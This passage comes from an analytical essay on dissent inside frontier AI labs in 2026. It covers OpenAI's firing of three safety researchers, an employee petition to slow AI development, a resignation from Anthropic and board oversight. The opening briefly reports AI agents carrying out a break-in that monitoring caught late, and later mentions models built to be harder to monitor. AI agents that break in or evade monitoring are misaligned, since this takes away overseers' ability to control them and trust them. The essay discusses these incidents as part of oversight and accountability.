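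The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. In late October, the company said it had replayed the incident with new monitoring tools, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. A replay makes such tools look better than they are, because their designers already know what happened, but this one still suggests that closer monitoring could have given OpenAI time to stop the agents.

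According to the lawmakers, OpenAI has paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after the break-in. Fixing the problem the two employees had objected to would have been much less disruptive than this pause.

### A petition that chief executives signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It calls on the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the speed of automated AI development. By late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it. Korbak and his colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394.

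Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it too. So did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Jared Kaplan, who has served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Junior researchers who signed were agreeing with their bosses, so the many signatures don't show widespread dissent.

The signers also accept the main premise of Anthropic's position. They write that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February for dropping its promise to keep its own risk acceptable whatever rivals did. The signers address their request to the government, so their employers can carry on as before while waiting for an answer.

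A way to tell whether a statement is dissent is to ask whether an executive could sign it without changing any plans.

| Statement | Could an executive sign it and change nothing? |
|---|---|
| The world needs a way to slow AI development | Yes |
| Our company should slow down if its main rivals do the same | Probably, as long as the rivals have not agreed |
| Our company should slow down now, even if no rival does | No |

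*Pacing the Frontier* contains the first of these. No lab has published how many employees would sign the third, which would be a much better measure of disagreement with the lab's official view.

Some signers added comments that go further than the common text. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that slowing down would provide much-needed time, but that nobody is willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

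Schulman also thought the statement would help establish common knowledge, meaning that people would know that others were worried and that everyone else knew it too. Common knowledge is useful even if the statement isn't dissent. An engineer who privately doubts the pace of development can see hundreds of colleagues' names on it, much as Asch's subjects could hear one other person give the right answer. An employee who later wants to delay a particular model can also quote the chief executive.

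### Coxon's resignation

Coxon rejected the race itself, which the petition's signers did not have to do. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset, and resigned over the prospect of AI that improves itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). In posts quoted in Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

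Axios reported that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He said this meant he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. However, new Anthropic employees' first stock vests after only six months, so he had probably been there for about four. He had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for a total of three years, long enough to know how their researchers think, but he may not have learned how Anthropic's executives settle disputes about releases.

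Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports a more specific complaint from Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in February. Sharma wrote that the safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". Coxon, by contrast, had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Both accounts could be true, since people can feel pressure without giving in to it and may see different parts of a large company. An outside reviewer could learn more from Sharma's complaint by asking which decisions the pressure had affected.

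The two resignations from Anthropic suggest that people who could have argued inside the company thought they would achieve more, or feel better, by leaving. Neither resignation shows that Anthropic punished anyone for disagreeing.

### Two accounts of the firings

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The company said on 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The researchers responded a week later in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI replied the next morning that it had acted after "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

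The table sets out what each side has said in public. The last column lists facts that both sides accept or that one side has admitted against its own interest.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | Not in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke policies on handling sensitive information | Balesni believes it was for putting safety before the company's near-term interests | OpenAI dismissed all three at about the same time |
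| Were the rules clear? | Yes | No, because the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation | The investigation required staff to work with outsiders |
| Did Korbak break them by talking to METR? | It has not linked the dismissals to METR | OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job | Korbak was METR's technical contact |
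| Did Balesni share too much? | It has not said what he shared | He removed sensitive details first and kept his managers informed | He discussed his work with people outside the company |
| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | It has given no details | She had access for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | She opened the message |
| Was this punishment for speaking up? | No | They suspect that it was | All three had recently posted about safety or about pacing AI development |

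Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) relays the last entry from a CNBC report. The entry only weakly supports the suspicion of retaliation. Hundreds of OpenAI employees, including the chief scientist, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so calling for a slower pace cannot have been enough to get someone dismissed.

OpenAI told TechCrunch that it had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. It did not directly answer when the outlet asked which policies the three had broken. A company can have good reasons to withhold such details, including former employees' privacy and the sensitivity of the information, but without them nobody outside can check the claim.

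The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's newest models used a technique that could make them harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their own efforts to persuade companies to limit such techniques. According to the letter, there were rumors about a board memo, which the company had never raised with them.

### The Signal messages

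Later reports suggest that the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt worked at the time for Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI had let in for six days, along with METR, to investigate the break-in.

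By Korbak's own account, OpenAI objected to how he communicated rather than to the communication itself. An executive could sincerely want staff to work with outside evaluators and still object to conversations that are automatically deleted. California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena at about the same time, and a company under investigation needs to keep records.

This doesn't show that anyone revealed a secret. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and the three say they never shared confidential information outside the company. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That would be sensitive if true, but it doesn't sound like evidence of a hidden danger the public needed to know about.

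An impartial reviewer could settle much of this by comparing any surviving messages with the rules in force in August. The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offense. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked for answers by 13 November. It is unclear whether OpenAI replied by then, or whether any of the researchers has sued.

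A lawsuit based on whistleblower law would face a difficulty. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, explained that California protects people who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who disclose information to private groups or the press. He thought such disclosures probably shouldn't be protected, though he didn't judge whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three.

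There is a good argument for that limit. If the law protected disclosures to any group concerned with safety, an employee could give valuable secrets to almost anyone. But OpenAI had invited METR in. A narrower law could protect employees who answer questions from an evaluator their own company has appointed, at least on the subjects the evaluator is there to examine. Otherwise a company could invite outside scrutiny and then punish the employees whose answers made it effective.

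### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances." In 2024, the company dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder. In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed plans for AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false," the radio station KFGO reported.

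In all three cases, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to the person's conduct. A company that wanted to remove critics without admitting it would give that reason, but so would a company with thousands of employees that sometimes has to dismiss people for misconduct, some of whom happen to be critics. Many people who work on safety at OpenAI have criticized something, so dismissing one of them for a genuine breach will often look like retaliation.

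Outsiders could distinguish retaliation from ordinary discipline only if they knew how OpenAI treats similar conduct by people who have not criticized it. If a salesperson received a warning for using disappearing messages with a client, while a safety researcher lost their job for similar conduct, that would be strong evidence of retaliation. OpenAI could give such comparisons to an outside investigator without publishing them.

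### Unclear rules and silence

Korbak and colleagues wrote partly on behalf of the people who still work at OpenAI. They said that until the week of the dismissals, staff could disagree openly, and the company encouraged them to draw on independent safety groups. They argued that if behavior that was normal in September could end a career in October, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

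Their description of the old culture is probably too generous. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left the company, described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). He also said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. Both accounts may be true, since a company can tolerate fierce internal arguments while controlling what reaches the public. The two employees who warned about monitoring were apparently free to speak, but their warnings made no difference.

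The claim about unclear rules does not depend on whether the old culture was as good as they remember. Suppose a researcher has ten useful conversations a month with outside experts, and one of those conversations breaks a rule. A researcher who knows which one can drop it and keep the other nine.

Now suppose the researcher knows only that the company dismissed someone over a conversation of this kind. Each of the ten has a 1 in 10 chance of being forbidden. If a forbidden conversation carries a 5 percent chance of dismissal, and dismissal would cost the researcher $2 million in unvested stock, the expected cost of each conversation is

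0.1 × 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $10,000.

Few conversations about safety are worth $10,000 to the person having them, even if they are worth far more to everyone else. A cautious researcher will therefore give up all ten conversations, and the company loses nine harmless ones to stop one, even though no one threatened the researcher.

POGO's review of federal dissent channels supports part of this. Many employees feared retaliation, but some who had used a channel reported none. Fear can therefore be more common than punishment, as one would expect if employees are guessing at the risk.

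In Asch's experiments, losing an ally mattered less when the ally left the room than when the ally joined the majority. This suggests that OpenAI's remaining dissenters are better off than if the three had publicly changed their minds. However, nobody in Asch's experiments thought the ally had been removed for giving the right answers. Colleagues who watch a security guard walk someone out of the building, as Korbak says happened to him, may conclude that the person was removed for dissenting.

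To measure the effect of a dismissal properly, a researcher would need to survey the same employees before and after it, and compare them with similar employees who had less reason to feel threatened. OpenAI has such groups, since some of its safety staff work closely with outside evaluators and others rarely do. If the first group raised far fewer concerns in November than in September, while the second raised about as many, fear would be a likely explanation. The end of the Hugging Face investigation would also reduce contact with outsiders, so the study would have to count concerns and not just conversations.

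There is much less public evidence from inside OpenAI. The three say their former colleagues are afraid, but they presumably heard this from friends, who are not a random sample. Forlini describes continuing debate within the company, which suggests that at least some people were still talking. But the most frightened employees are the least likely to say so to a journalist or a former colleague.

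The researchers may have added to the fear themselves. Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". An employee who had believed OpenAI's explanation might become more careful after reading that. That doesn't mean Wang was wrong to write it, but it makes it harder to blame the silence on the dismissals alone.

OpenAI tried to reassure its staff with a memo from a research leader, which Bot Mutiny quotes from TechCrunch. The memo praised the three researchers' work and included the sentence "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Employees who believe this still don't know which messages they may send to which outsiders. The three had asked OpenAI to set this out, and according to the memo, the company agrees with their recommendations. OpenAI could publish the rules without discussing anyone's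 dismissal, and employees could follow them without having to trust either side.

### A critic on OpenAI's board

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who warns that people could permanently lose control of AI, joined OpenAI's board in September. As a board member, he has much more authority than the three other internal critics OpenAI lost around that time.

Christiano is an unusual dissenter because, as a director, he has a vote. The staff of Israel's devil's advocate office could send papers to the head of military intelligence, but they relied on his trust and could not block anything. A director can ask executives for documents and put an objection on record, and the chief executive is supposed to answer to the board. Christiano also holds the views he expresses, so colleagues can't treat them as part of an assigned role.

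A single director can still lose every vote. Directors also have to keep the board's discussions confidential, so a worried employee may never find out that a director shares their concerns. And OpenAI can point to Christiano's presence on the board as a sign of its openness whether or not he changes any decisions.

OpenAI's history shows that this kind of authority can be fragile. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he quickly returned. Fortune reported that three directors who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence lost their seats at that time. They had more formal power than any employee, and they lost their positions because they used it. Kokotajlo, who was already worried about the company's culture, gave this as one reason he lost confidence.

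Christiano's appointment did not prevent the dismissals a few weeks later, but they are weak evidence about his influence. Boards seldom decide whether to dismiss individual researchers, and he may not have known about the investigation. The letter is a better test of him and his fellow directors. If OpenAI gives outside auditors the access that Altman promised, or declines to release a profitable model because people can't follow its reasoning, the board's minutes may show whether a director who feared losing control pressed for that decision.

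### Anthropic as a public company

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. By November 2026, the company had more than 5,000 employees. Nolan (2026) interviewed three former employees and two other people familiar with the company for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. They said Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five people are a small sample, and former employees may be more critical than those who stayed, but the five had seen the change themselves.

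Growth can bring in new kinds of disagreement. Someone who joined Anthropic to sell software to banks may think the company's fears are exaggerated, which is also dissent. But this kind of dissent makes life harder for an employee who thinks the company is moving too fast.

Asch found that one ally greatly reduced conformity, so it matters how likely a doubter is to have one nearby. Suppose half of a small company's staff privately think it should slow down. In a team of eight, each of them has a 99 percent chance that at least one of the other seven agrees. If the company grows and the share falls to one in ten, the chance falls to about 52 percent, so nearly half of the doubters will be alone on their teams, even though there may be more of them in total than before.

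Anthropic employees were still disagreeing openly in September. Two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon's posts, according to Huamani, who did not mention any punishment. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead safety work there, also wrote publicly about how worried the company's staff are. Most companies would allow less openness about a former employee who had just accused them of gambling with people's lives.

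However, the two who agreed with Coxon may have meant only that AI is dangerous, which Anthropic also believes, and not that the company should stop racing to build it. There would be stronger evidence that Anthropic tolerates dissent if an employee publicly argued for stopping, stayed at the company and was later promoted.

Anthropic's leaders say the culture is intact. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to create a "race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful as well as successful. The spokesperson's statement describes the strategy but not how the company treats people who say the strategy is wrong.

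More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI outside the company's San Francisco headquarters that day. Some of Anthropic's former allies have also become harsh critics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler's acquaintances are not a representative sample of the field, but employees with doubts can now find plenty of support outside the company. They may also find it harder to raise those doubts at work if colleagues associate them with the protesters.

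Anthropic's market value closed at about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading and had fallen back toward $1 trillion by 28 November. Employees can now see every day how bad news affects their savings. A public warning about an unreleased model could move the share price, so the company's lawyers also have a reason to read it first. Coxon posted his criticism two months before the listing, when he had no stock and the company had no public shareholders. The next employee who agrees with him will probably have to consider both their own stock and the public shareholders.
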